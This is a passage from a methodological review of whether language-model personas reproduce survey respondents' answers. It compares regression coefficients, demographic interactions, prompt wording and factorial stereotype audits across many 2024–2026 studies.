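Part of that advantage comes from training on survey data, although the method also beat other trained models. Summing changes to a model's weights also differs from summing shifts in its answers, because the answers do not depend linearly on the weights. Cao and colleagues leave modeling interactions to future work.

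The recombination test raises the question of why a researcher who already has survey data would need a language model, since adding the real shifts requires only the survey's figures for each attribute. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend judging synthetic respondents against multilevel regression and poststratification, the standard method for small groups. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a preregistered study, made a similar comparison for groups defined by sex and age. Partial pooling, which uses information from the rest of the sample to improve estimates for small groups, gave better estimates than synthetic respondents, but it had no such advantage over synthetic answers used as an additional predictor in a statistical model.

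### How far the result extends

Like the human evidence, the results for models cover only Americans' answers to closed questions in English. The real answers are also several years old and the prompts did not mention a date, so some of the measured error may reflect changes in opinion since then. Such changes cannot fully explain models' poor accuracy, because models also make large errors on a recent survey. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 simulated 6,700 panel members' answers to a January 2026 survey, their average errors were 13.3 and 11.4 percentage points.

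Models might also collapse because they have memorized published survey tables. Researchers have released the Pew results for single groups in a widely used dataset, but no comparable tables for crossed groups, so a model could answer a combined prompt by repeating the results for one of the single groups. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's single-attribute answers are most accurate. But when Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided the contests into thirds by accuracy, they found almost identical collapse rates of 78.5, 78.0 and 78.7%.

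They did not preregister the study, and its results depend on many choices, including the similarity measure and the noise model. The main figures hold in both odd- and even-numbered waves, with collapse rates of 77.8% and 78.9%, which shows that the result is stable across questions. This comparison is a weaker test of the method, which was the same for both halves. The halves also overlap, with 84% of the people in the smaller half appearing in the larger one.

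The evidence on recent models is limited. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only two survey waves, with 143 questions about crime, personal worries and science. Their three-attribute profiles used only age, gender, race and income, so the results don't show how these models combine three attributes when party or religion is included. On the same two waves, the race deficit was 6.2 points in GPT-5.5, 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 7.3 in the older models. These differences hint that the choice of attribute can change between models even if the rate of collapse does not.

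No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Rahul and colleagues cite the study as one of the two closest to their critique of audits, but they do not repeat its comparison. A replication would be most useful if it still compared shifts, which the population error does not affect, and ran current models on all 15 waves.

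## Regressions fitted to real and simulated respondents

Social scientists usually analyze survey answers with a regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute with the others held fixed. To test whether simulated respondents would lead to the same conclusions as real ones, a researcher can write a persona prompt for each person in a real survey, ask the model the same questions, and fit the same regression to both sets of answers. The two samples then have the same mix of attributes, so any difference between their coefficients, apart from noise, comes from the answers.

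A regression on the combined data makes the comparison direct. If S is 1 for simulated answers and 0 for real ones,

y = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB + S × (d0 + d1A + d2B + d3AB).

The b terms describe the real respondents, and the d terms measure how far the language model's simulated respondents differ from them. The simulated interaction is b3 + d3, so it matches the human one only if d3 is close to zero. If the analyst fits a separate regression to each sample, the standard error of d3 is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the real and simulated interactions. Adding simulated answers reduces only s₂, so the size of the human survey limits how precisely the analyst can check the simulated interaction against the human one.

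### Equal averages, different coefficients

Many sets of coefficients produce the same average. In this invented example, the four groups are equally large and the figures are the percentages of respondents who agree with a statement.

| | Real survey | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats without degrees | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Democrats with degrees | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Republicans without degrees | 45 | 40 | 35 |
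| Republicans with degrees | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Overall average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Averaged effect of being a Republican | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Averaged effect of a degree | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Interaction | −20 | 0 | +20 |

Both simulations match the survey's overall average and both of its main effects. But a degree raises agreement only among Democrats in the survey and only among Republicans in Simulation 2. Comparing only averages and main effects would not reveal this difference.

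### Coefficients in two election surveys

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran an early and much-cited test of this kind in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. Each profile stated age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated various social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times per profile.

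Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a wide margin, because the standard deviation is that of individual answers, but the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also largely right. The regressions agreed much less closely. Bisbee and colleagues fitted one for each of 11 rated groups in each year, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between real and simulated answers. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. The simulated effects of ideology were the most accurate. The effects of party were in the right direction but too strong, and those of most other attributes were considerably less accurate.

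These regressions multiply each attribute by the source of the data (the S above) but never by another attribute, so they test only main effects. A separate comparison of prompts is more relevant to how attributes combine. A prompt that stated only the political attributes gave almost the same average error as the full profile, which added six demographic attributes. The model may have ignored those six, or they may carry little extra information about these feelings once party and ideology are known.

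ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and the coefficients fitted to its answers were not stable even when it was current. The same prompt gave more moderate ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. Later studies have used newer models and covered other subjects and countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), for example, tested two open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries and concluded that the simulated answers mostly reflect assumptions about the country. A few studies have also given the model far more information about each person.

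### Interactions in a study of retirement saving

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared product terms in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*. They replicated a 2005 study in which Jacobs-Lawson and Hershey surveyed 270 working Americans aged 25 to 45. That study measured how much people had saved for retirement and three possible influences on saving: how much they thought about the future, how much they knew about financial planning, and how willing they were to take financial risks. Its hierarchical regression added predictors in stages, first the three scales, then the product of each pair, then the product of all three.

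For the simulated version, Garzón and colleagues chose 270 people from the 2004 General Social Survey with a similar age range, gender balance and level of schooling. They built three agents for each person with Qwen3 14B, a small open model. The first received only the person's age, gender and country. The second also received income, education, marital status and employment. The third received the person's other survey answers as well, 465 items on average. The table gives the standardized coefficients, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

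| Predictor | People | Seven attributes | Three attributes | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | **0.51** | **0.60** | **0.64** | **0.83** |
| Future outlook | **0.25** | **0.19** | **0.18** | **0.09** |
| Risk tolerance | **0.16** | **0.16** | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge × outlook | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 | **0.09** |
| Knowledge × risk | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Risk × outlook | **0.13** | −0.02 | −0.01 | **−0.09** |
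| All three | **−0.19** | −0.05 | −0.08 | **−0.09** |
| Share of variance explained | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The agents with seven attributes reproduced the main effects well, but only the agents with survey answers had significant interactions. Garzón and colleagues conclude that survey answers let a model capture relationships that it would miss with demographics alone, though they acknowledge important discrepancies in the size and direction of the effects.

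The discrepancies are serious enough to undermine the conclusion. Of the three significant interactions, the three-way term has the right sign but is half the human size, risk × outlook has the wrong sign, and knowledge × outlook does not exist in the human data. Across the four product terms, the coefficients differ from the human values by an average of 0.12 for agents given survey answers, 0.11 for agents with seven attributes, and 0.10 for agents with three. Predicting no interactions would also have given an average error of 0.10. On the main effects, the error is 0.20 for agents given survey answers and only 0.05 for those with seven attributes.

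The difference in significance between the agents is also less informative than it looks, because it partly reflects precision. The standard errors of the two-way terms, calculated by dividing each coefficient by its t statistic, are roughly twice as large for the seven-attribute agents as for the survey-answer agents. The three-way terms for the two kinds of agent, −0.05 and −0.09, differ by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the two estimates are treated as independent. This difference is too small, given its standard error, to establish that one kind of agent has a stronger three-way interaction than the other.

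A breakdown of the three-way interaction shows that its coefficient can have the right sign even when the pattern of effects is wrong. The figures are the effect of risk tolerance on saving at each combination of levels on the other two scales.

| Future outlook | Knowledge | People | Survey-answer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Strong | Low | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Weak | High | 0.20 | 0.41 |
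| Weak | Low | 0.05 | 0.24 |

In both columns, knowledge weakens the effect of risk tolerance among those with a strong future outlook and strengthens it among the rest, so the three-way interaction has the same sign. But among people, risk tolerance matters most for those with a strong future outlook, while among the agents it matters most for those without one. An adviser who relied on the agents would therefore direct advice about risk to the wrong group.

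All of these interactions are between psychological scales, not demographic attributes, which limits their relevance to persona prompts. A prompt states a persona's race or gender, but the model generates the persona's outlook, knowledge and risk tolerance, along with its savings. The product terms therefore measure how some simulated answers relate to others, not how the model combines the attributes in the prompt. Even if the effects of race and gender were exactly additive, the model's answers could show any pattern among these scales.

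The responses of agents with few attributes also vary little, which leaves little room for an interaction to appear. On the seven-point scale of future outlook, the standard deviation was 0.16 for agents with three attributes, 0.52 for those with seven and 0.61 for those with survey answers. The study used one model. Its agents also represent different people from the original respondents, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between the two samples.

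### Demographic effects on taste, loneliness and work attitudes

Recent studies of demographic attributes cover more people and better models but concentrate on main effects. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate all 9,249 respondents in a 2012 American survey of the arts. The simulated respondents said whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. For each genre, the researchers fitted the same linear regression to the real and simulated answers, with age, income, gender, race, education and urban residence as predictors. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points. The simulated figures are the real coefficients plus the estimated bias.

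| Effect on liking a genre | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman, on Broadway musicals | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Being a woman, on pop | +8.3 | +41.1 |
| Being a woman, on country | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Being white, on folk | +9.9 | +48.3 |
| Being white, on reggae | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Being white, on pop | +7.5 | −16.5 |

The models exaggerated modest tendencies into stereotypes and removed or reversed some effects that did not fit a stereotype. They linked higher income to a taste for classical music and jazz, although income has almost no effect on either in the real survey. Ma and colleagues suggest that models learn from what people write about culture, such as the idea that opera is for the elite, rather than from a representative record of what people enjoy.

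These profiles had seven attributes, so race can keep a very large effect even when a prompt includes many others. That complicates the finding of Rennard and Xypolopoulos that race tends to lose influence when other attributes are added. Model outputs may be especially prone to racial stereotypes about musical taste. For pop, gender and race both have sizable effects. Either each persona reflected both attributes, or some personas reflected mainly one and some mainly the other, and averaged effects cannot distinguish these possibilities. The regressions don't include a product term for race and gender, which would have been informative.

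*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) comes closer to testing an interaction, in this case between age and country. It compares real and simulated answers to a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9. Each simulated respondent had only an age group and a country. In the real data, adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 or older in all four countries. The table gives the older group's average score minus the younger group's.

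| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden | Sweden minus Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +0.93 | +1.23 | +1.37 | +0.03 | −1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.23 | +0.65 | +0.39 | −0.47 | −1.12 |

Mistral simulated older people as lonelier than younger people in every country, though only slightly in Sweden, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Only DeepSeek got the direction of the age gap right in every country, but its average scores were too low for both age groups. In France, it underestimated each group's average by about 0.7 points, so the errors nearly canceled out in the gap. A model can therefore get the coefficients right and the averages wrong, or the reverse.

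Li and colleagues analyzed each country separately and did not test an interaction between age and country. The last column of the table gives that interaction for the two countries with the smallest and largest human gaps. The human value of −0.41 has a margin of error of about ±0.5, judging from the published intervals, so people may not show an interaction. Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra show interactions nearly three times as large. By the same rough calculation, each differs from the human value by more than chance would explain.

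However, neither the simulated nor the human estimates are very stable. Across three wordings of the prompt's introduction, GPT-5.6 Terra's age gap in Sweden ranged from −1.70 to +0.90. The human benchmark also depends on the sample. The gap in France minus the gap in Italy is −0.11 in the main survey, which recruited people at random, but +0.83 in a parallel survey of online volunteers.

The most favorable results for simulation come from *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a study of work attitudes. The study gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed a 68-item questionnaire. It then altered only one field of each profile and measured how much the answers changed.

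| Field changed | Average shift in the models | Average difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 SD | 0.46 SD |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 SD | 0.44 SD |
| Woman or man | 0.06 SD | not significant |

The shifts for role and education went in the same direction as the human ones more than 99% of the time. The match in size is less exact than it appears, because changing one field holds the others fixed, while real managers also differ from other employees in age, education and sector. The human education figure is based on only 15 people with secondary education. These contrasts are also main effects, but the same design could measure an interaction by comparing the effect of changing the role to manager in female and male personas.

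The simulated data were not a safe basis for further analysis, even though they reproduced main effects well. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a prediction model on simulated respondents and applied it to real ones, its average R² was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a model trained on real respondents. A negative R² means that guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate. They also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another. All seven were absent in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated data.

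### Testing a demographic product term

A limited search found no study that fits an interaction between two demographic attributes, such as race by gender or education by party, to both real and simulated respondents. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fits a race-by-gender term, but only to the answers of AI companion personas on questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. Its audit can show, for example, that a model treats Asian men differently from white men, but not whether real people's answers to the same questionnaires show the same interaction.

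A significant product term is weak evidence of fidelity without a human estimate to compare it with. Interactions can be positive or negative, so one that arises from an unrelated quirk of the model will match the sign of the human interaction about half the time. Significance is also easier to reach in simulated data, because the samples can be very large and the responses can vary less. In the election surveys, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real respondents and 16.1 among simulated ones. With half the standard deviation, an effect of the same size needs about a quarter of the sample to reach significance. The three-way interaction of −0.09 in the retirement study had a similar advantage, and would have narrowly missed the 5% threshold with the standard error from the human study.

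Errors in the average can also create interactions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's personas liked classic rock 99% of the time, compared with 51% of real respondents. With the average already at 99%, two attributes that both raise liking can barely raise it further in combination, so a regression on the simulated answers would show a negative interaction regardless of what associations the model has learned about the two groups.

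A convincing match requires the same sign, a similar size and an interval narrow enough to rule out important differences. If the human interaction is −10 points with a standard error of 4, and the simulated one is −9 with a standard error of 0.5, the estimates look almost identical, but the difference between them has a margin of about ±8 points. The true human interaction could be −2, in which case the simulated one is more than four times as large. An interval for d3 that includes zero is therefore not enough to show a match, since it may be wide only because the survey was small. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

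Drummond and Fischhoff's regressions on General Social Survey data provide suitable human benchmarks. Researchers already build simulated respondents from this survey, so they could fit the same regressions to the simulated answers. They could then compare the education-by-conservatism product terms for real and simulated respondents, both on issues where people show an interaction and on issues where they do not.

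## Accuracy of one-attribute and multi-attribute profiles

Many studies test whether naming more attributes in a prompt brings a model's answers closer to those of the people described. The results are mixed. These studies do not measure interactions between attributes, and an accuracy score cannot show whether the attributes' effects are additive.

### Accurate answers without addition, and the reverse

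Collapse can hide exaggerated shifts, as the recombination test on Pew data suggested. The figures in this invented example are the percentages who agree with a statement.

| | No attribute | A | B | A and B | Interaction | Error for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 0 | |
| Model 1 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 55 | −20 | 0 |

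Model 1's two shifts add perfectly, as people's do, but each is 10 points too large. Its combined profile is therefore off by 20 points, compared with 10 points for either single profile and 15 points when the prompt names no attribute. Model 2's single shifts are also 10 points too large, but naming B has no effect when the prompt also names A. Its combined profile is exactly right despite this complete collapse.

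The error of a combined profile is a sum of four errors:

error in the reference + error in A's shift + error in B's shift + error in the interaction.

The total is 0 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 for Model 1 and 0 + 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 for Model 2. An accuracy score measures only the size of this total.

Changing a single attribute can also shift a model's answers in the wrong direction. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Korean citizens matched the direction of real differences between demographic groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Even if a model added shifts like these correctly, it would not accurately simulate groups defined by several attributes.

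### Ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were, on five-point scales. They did this with no profile, with one attribute (gender, age, race or education) and with each pair of attributes. The study compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings of matching people from a pool of 971 annotators. It measured how far the probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the people's ratings, given here in scale steps.

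Without a profile, instruction-tuned models were on average 0.19 steps farther from Black annotators than from White ones. Part of this gap arises because fewer Black annotators rated each text, and a distribution based on one or two ratings is hard to match. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers used one rating per group.

Adding a profile brought base models closer to every racial, gender and education group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average change was small, but the effect differed between groups. Across the three tasks, a White male profile moved these models 0.04 steps closer to White men, while a Black profile moved them 0.13 steps away from Black annotators. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where profiles moved the models 0.14 steps away from women, 0.30 from Black annotators and 0.35 from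 Black women.

Occhipinti and colleagues observe that these effects do not combine additively, since 0.35 is less than 0.14 + 0.30. But these are changes in distance from three different groups of annotators, which need not add even if the model's ratings do. The study also reports average ratings, which allow a more direct check. The table gives the results for offensiveness in instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures people's shifts from the average annotator and the models' shifts from their answers without a profile.

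| Profile | People's shift | Models' shift | Sum of the models' single shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 | |
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 | |
| Woman | +0.3 | +3.9 | |
| Man | +0.6 | −0.4 | |
| Black woman | +6.1 | +10.4 | +11.9 |
| Black man | +6.1 | +6.3 | +7.6 |
| White woman | −1.9 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| White man | −0.8 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The combined shifts are all within 1.5 points of the sums of the one-attribute shifts. The models exaggerate the shift by 2.8 points for Black annotators, 3.6 for women and 4.3 for Black women. This resembles Model 1, in which the combined profile is less accurate because exaggerated shifts add up.

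There is also little sign of collapse in these averages. If the models dropped one of the two attributes at random, each gap between profiles would shrink by about half when the prompt names both. The gap between the Black and White profiles is 10.6 points when the prompt names only race, and 8.8 among men and 9.9 among women when it also names gender. The gap between women and men is 4.3 points when the prompt names only gender, and 4.1 among Black profiles and 3.0 among White ones when it also names race.

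This seems to conflict with the collapse that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found on Pew questions. The tasks differ, and averaging may also hide a collapse. A model that used only the attribute that mattered more for each comment could still preserve much of both average gaps. The averages for different profiles also cover partly different comments, and the study gives no margins of error for these comparisons. Comparing the profiles comment by comment would be a stronger test.

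The politeness ratings show why the choice of reference matters. A White profile raised them by 5.1 points and a male profile by 2.0, but a White male profile raised them by 3.9. For all six combinations of race and gender, the shift was 1.8 to 3.2 points smaller than the sum of the two single-attribute shifts. Yet the gap between male and female profiles was similar for all races, at 0.7 to 1.6 points. One explanation is that any profile raises politeness ratings, so adding two single-attribute shifts counts this effect twice. Measuring shifts from a neutral profile, such as "you are an adult", would avoid the double counting.

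The models' initial politeness ratings were also far too low, averaging 38 compared with 58 for people. Almost any increase therefore made the ratings more accurate, whether or not it reflected the group. Only 5 of the 11 profiles in this analysis moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from other annotators.

### Testing every combination of attributes

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five labelling tasks, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They conclude that agreement with people peaks at one to three attributes and that the full set never helps. The table shows agreement on toxicity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages in the third column are calculated from the published scores.

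| Model | No profile | Average one-attribute profile | Best profile | All eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.271 (one attribute) | 0.231 |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.299 (two) | 0.258 |
| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.294 (three) | 0.240 |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.323 (two) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek | 0.100 | 0.064 | none beat 0.100 | 0.072 |

The full set clearly helped Qwen, and in all five models it did better than the average one-attribute profile. The peak at a few attributes is partly a result of selection. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attributes but only one way to choose all eight, and the best of 56 scores will usually beat a single score. Selection alone would favor four attributes, which allow 70 combinations, so a peak at fewer than four suggests that a few attributes are more useful than the rest.

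Other studies also suggest that the choice of attributes matters more than their number. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) chose five attributes for each survey question, including attitudes and behavior. Models' answers matched the population's better with these profiles than with no profile, and choosing attributes by their correlation with real answers worked better than asking a model to choose. In a marketing task, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that profiles with only age and gender predicted behavior with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7 to 52.7% for detailed customer profiles. Because the detailed profiles described customers in different terms, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding attributes.

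### Eight attributes in the World Values Survey

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima et al., 2026) compared prompts containing up to eight attributes with prompts containing none. Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B each answered 31 questions on behalf of more than 2,300 Americans, giving over 70,000 answers per model. Adding the profile lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the respondents' own from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama and raised it from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen. Neither change was significant. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

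Taday Morocho and colleagues also report that profiles distort the answers of some small groups. Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job, while Qwen's rose from 33.6% to 39.5% for farm owners, of whom there were only four. Only six of the 184 comparisons within subgroups were significant at the 10% level, and about 18 would be expected by chance. The evidence that profiles harm particular groups is therefore much weaker here than in the offensiveness ratings.

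Scoring each answer against one person's reply can also penalize a model that simulates a group faithfully. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement, a model that always agrees is right 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built profiles of 14,000 Europeans and found that the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers were closer than people's to the average for the profile, but their correlation with the matching person's answers was below 0.3. A longer profile could therefore make a model more predictable without making it more accurate about individuals.

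### Prompt wording and the sexism study

In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) asked two small models whether each of 7,958 tweets was sexist. Six people had labelled each tweet, one for each combination of two genders and three age groups. The table gives the correlation between the share of the model's six answers that were "yes" and the share of the six annotators who labelled the tweet sexist.

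| Profile | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Gender | 0.413 | 0.623 |
| Age | 0.540 | 0.588 |
| Gender and age | 0.522 | 0.588 |
| Gender, age and country | 0.555 | 0.552 |

Llama was most accurate with no profile. Among the profiles, the one naming all three attributes was the most accurate for Llama but the least accurate for Gemini. The ranking also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt told Llama to interpret the tweet from the profile's perspective, instead of mirroring the persona's "knowledge and abilities", the correlation for the three-attribute profile fell from 0.555 to 0.357, the lowest of the four profiles.

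A correlation is particularly uninformative about whether the effects of attributes add up, because it ignores any change that is the same for every tweet. If naming gender and age together raised the share of "yes" answers by 20 points on every tweet, the interaction could be very large, but the correlation would stay the same.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, studied wording more systematically. They tested five models with nine types of prompt, using 15 combinations of race and gender in writing tasks and eight in a survey task. Some prompts assigned the persona directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some described a third person, and others presented the attributes as answers in an interview. The prompts conveyed race and gender explicitly or through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

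Prompts that used an interview format or names produced fewer stereotypes. For Hispanic personas, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were not in English when the prompt was "Think of a Hispanic woman" or similar, but all were in English when the prompt used the interview format. On survey questions, when the prompt stated the attributes explicitly, the interview format reduced the average distance between the most accurate model's answers and those of real groups from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

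Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a profile had a worse effect when the prompt used an interview format. They compared each profile with a prompt in the same format that had no profile, while Lutz and colleagues compared different ways of stating a profile, so the two results are compatible. An interview format could improve a model's answers overall and still reduce the benefit of naming the attributes.

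### Turning accuracy studies into tests of addition

Several of these studies already have most of the answers needed to test addition.

| Study | Profiles tested | What a test of addition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | none, one attribute, two attributes | a neutral profile, and comparisons on the same texts |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | every combination | average ratings instead of agreement scores |
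| Taday Morocho and colleagues | none, up to eight attributes | one-attribute prompts, or product terms fitted to the existing answers |
| Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | none, gender, age, both, both with country | the share of "yes" answers for each profile, and prompts that name country alone |
| Lutz and colleagues | race and gender together | prompts with neither attribute and with each one alone |

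Of the two options for the World Values Survey study, only one-attribute prompts would measure the shift from each attribute in isolation. Names pose a further difficulty for Lutz and colleagues. Dropping the title from "Ms. Garcia" removes the cue to gender and keeps the one to ethnicity, but a title and surname cannot convey gender alone because any surname may suggest an ethnicity.

Researchers could also use the sexism data to test whether gender and age interact in the model's labels as they do in people's. Each tweet has a label from every combination of gender and age group, so researchers could calculate how much the gap between women's and men's labels differs between the youngest and oldest annotators, and do the same for the model. With 7,958 tweets, the human estimate would have a margin of error of at most about ±2 percentage points if the labels were independent. The real margin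 would be wider because the same annotators labelled many tweets.

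## Factorial audits that vary several attributes at once

In a factorial audit, researchers cross the possible values of several attributes and ask a model the same questions about every combination. In survey data, attributes are correlated, as race and party are in the United States, and some groups can be small. An auditor can avoid both problems by pairing every value of one attribute with every value of another equally often and by making every group large. But a factorial audit examines only the model's outputs, so it can show whether attributes interact in the model's responses, not whether they interact in people's. An interaction that it finds could be a stereotype or an accurate picture of real people.

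Audits have covered hiring, education, matchmaking and economic advice. According to Rahul and colleagues, few of these audits test combinations of attributes systematically, and many change one attribute at a time.

### How often attributes interact

In an early large-scale audit, *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) studied the smallest version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face. The model completed 28 versions of a sentence such as "The Black woman works as a ...", 7,000 times each. Each version used "man" or "woman", either alone or after one of 13 labels for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics.

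Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions to predict whether the model would name each common job, with terms for gender, each label and their products. The product terms were significant at the 5% level in about a third of cases, ranging from 16% for white women to 38% for Hispanic women. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so many of these interactions are real features of GPT-2's completions. Most are small, however, and with 7,000 completions per sentence, even a weak interaction can reach significance. Adding gender to a regression raised its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while adding the product terms raised it by 0.4. The result also applies only to prompts that use the words "works as a", because the audit tested no other wording.

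Rahul and colleagues tested many more combinations with IndiPersona, a dataset of 10,000 synthetic Indian personas. The personas vary in gender identity (three values), age (five), sexual orientation (four), socioeconomic status (six), religion (six), and caste or community (31). They assigned the attributes independently, except that a persona's religion had to be one in which its caste occurs. Each persona appears in a short scene. A model then rates 82 statements about the persona, such as that the person is the life of the party, from five questionnaires on personality, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. They analyzed the ratings individually and as nine scale scores. They audited 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

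On the scale scores, Addis, a test for departures from the additive prediction, flagged an average of 22 of the 738 tested pairs of values in the open models, or 3.0%. It flagged 11 pairs in DeepSeek. The older rule, which flags a group that lies farther from the average than either attribute alone, flagged 52 pairs per open model, or 7.1%. Only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both. The older rule's count is not evidence of interactions, because purely additive answers can produce as many flags. The rule also missed one of the most consistent interactions, for heterosexual transgender personas, in 12 of the 13 open models.

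The interactions that Addis flagged are concentrated in a few combinations of attributes. Gender identity and sexual orientation form the largest pairing in every model. Its 12 combinations make up less than 2% of the tested pairs but a third of the flags. Queer transgender and heterosexual transgender personas depart from the additive prediction in all 13 open models, and queer men do so in 12. Per-item regression and MAIHDA also flagged these three combinations in at least 12 models, so the result does not depend on Addis.

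These three findings are not independent, because departures from an additive model must balance out along each row and column of a crossed table. One unusual combination therefore makes others in its row and column look unusual too. When Rahul and colleagues added a term for queer transgender personas to the regression, queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models. When they added a term for queer men instead, queer transgender personas remained significant in all 13.

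The models attribute more extraversion and agreeableness, and less anxiety, to queer transgender personas than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The differences on any one scale are small. In a typical model, the anxiety score is 0.28 points lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. One possible explanation is that the labels overlap. If "transgender" and "queer" each make a persona seem more anxious, the second label may add little because the first already conveys much of the same information.

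Other flags may arise simply because models react to contradictory descriptions. Because attributes were assigned independently, some men were described as lesbian, and on the separate statements Addis flagged this combination in 11 of the 13 open models.

### Changing two labels and holding the rest fixed

To test specific interactions more directly, Rahul and colleagues built *counterfactual quartets*, each consisting of four versions of the same persona. One version keeps both of the original labels, two versions change one label each, and the fourth changes both. For gender identity and orientation, the interaction is

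(queer transgender person − queer man) − (heterosexual transgender person − heterosexual man).

The scene and the other four attributes are the same in all four versions, so their separate effects cancel out. Any interaction must come from the two labels, at least within these prompts. Keeping everything else the same also makes the estimate more precise than a comparison of different personas.

The table gives the size of the interaction across the whole profile of answers, corrected for noise. The last row is a reference point, because Rahul and colleagues did not expect such small changes in age and class to interact. The last column gives the number of open models in which an interaction is larger than this reference point with 95% confidence.

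| First label changed | Second label changed | Median size | Models above the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person | Heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman | Heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit | Rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen | Middle class to upper middle class | 0.47 | (yardstick) |

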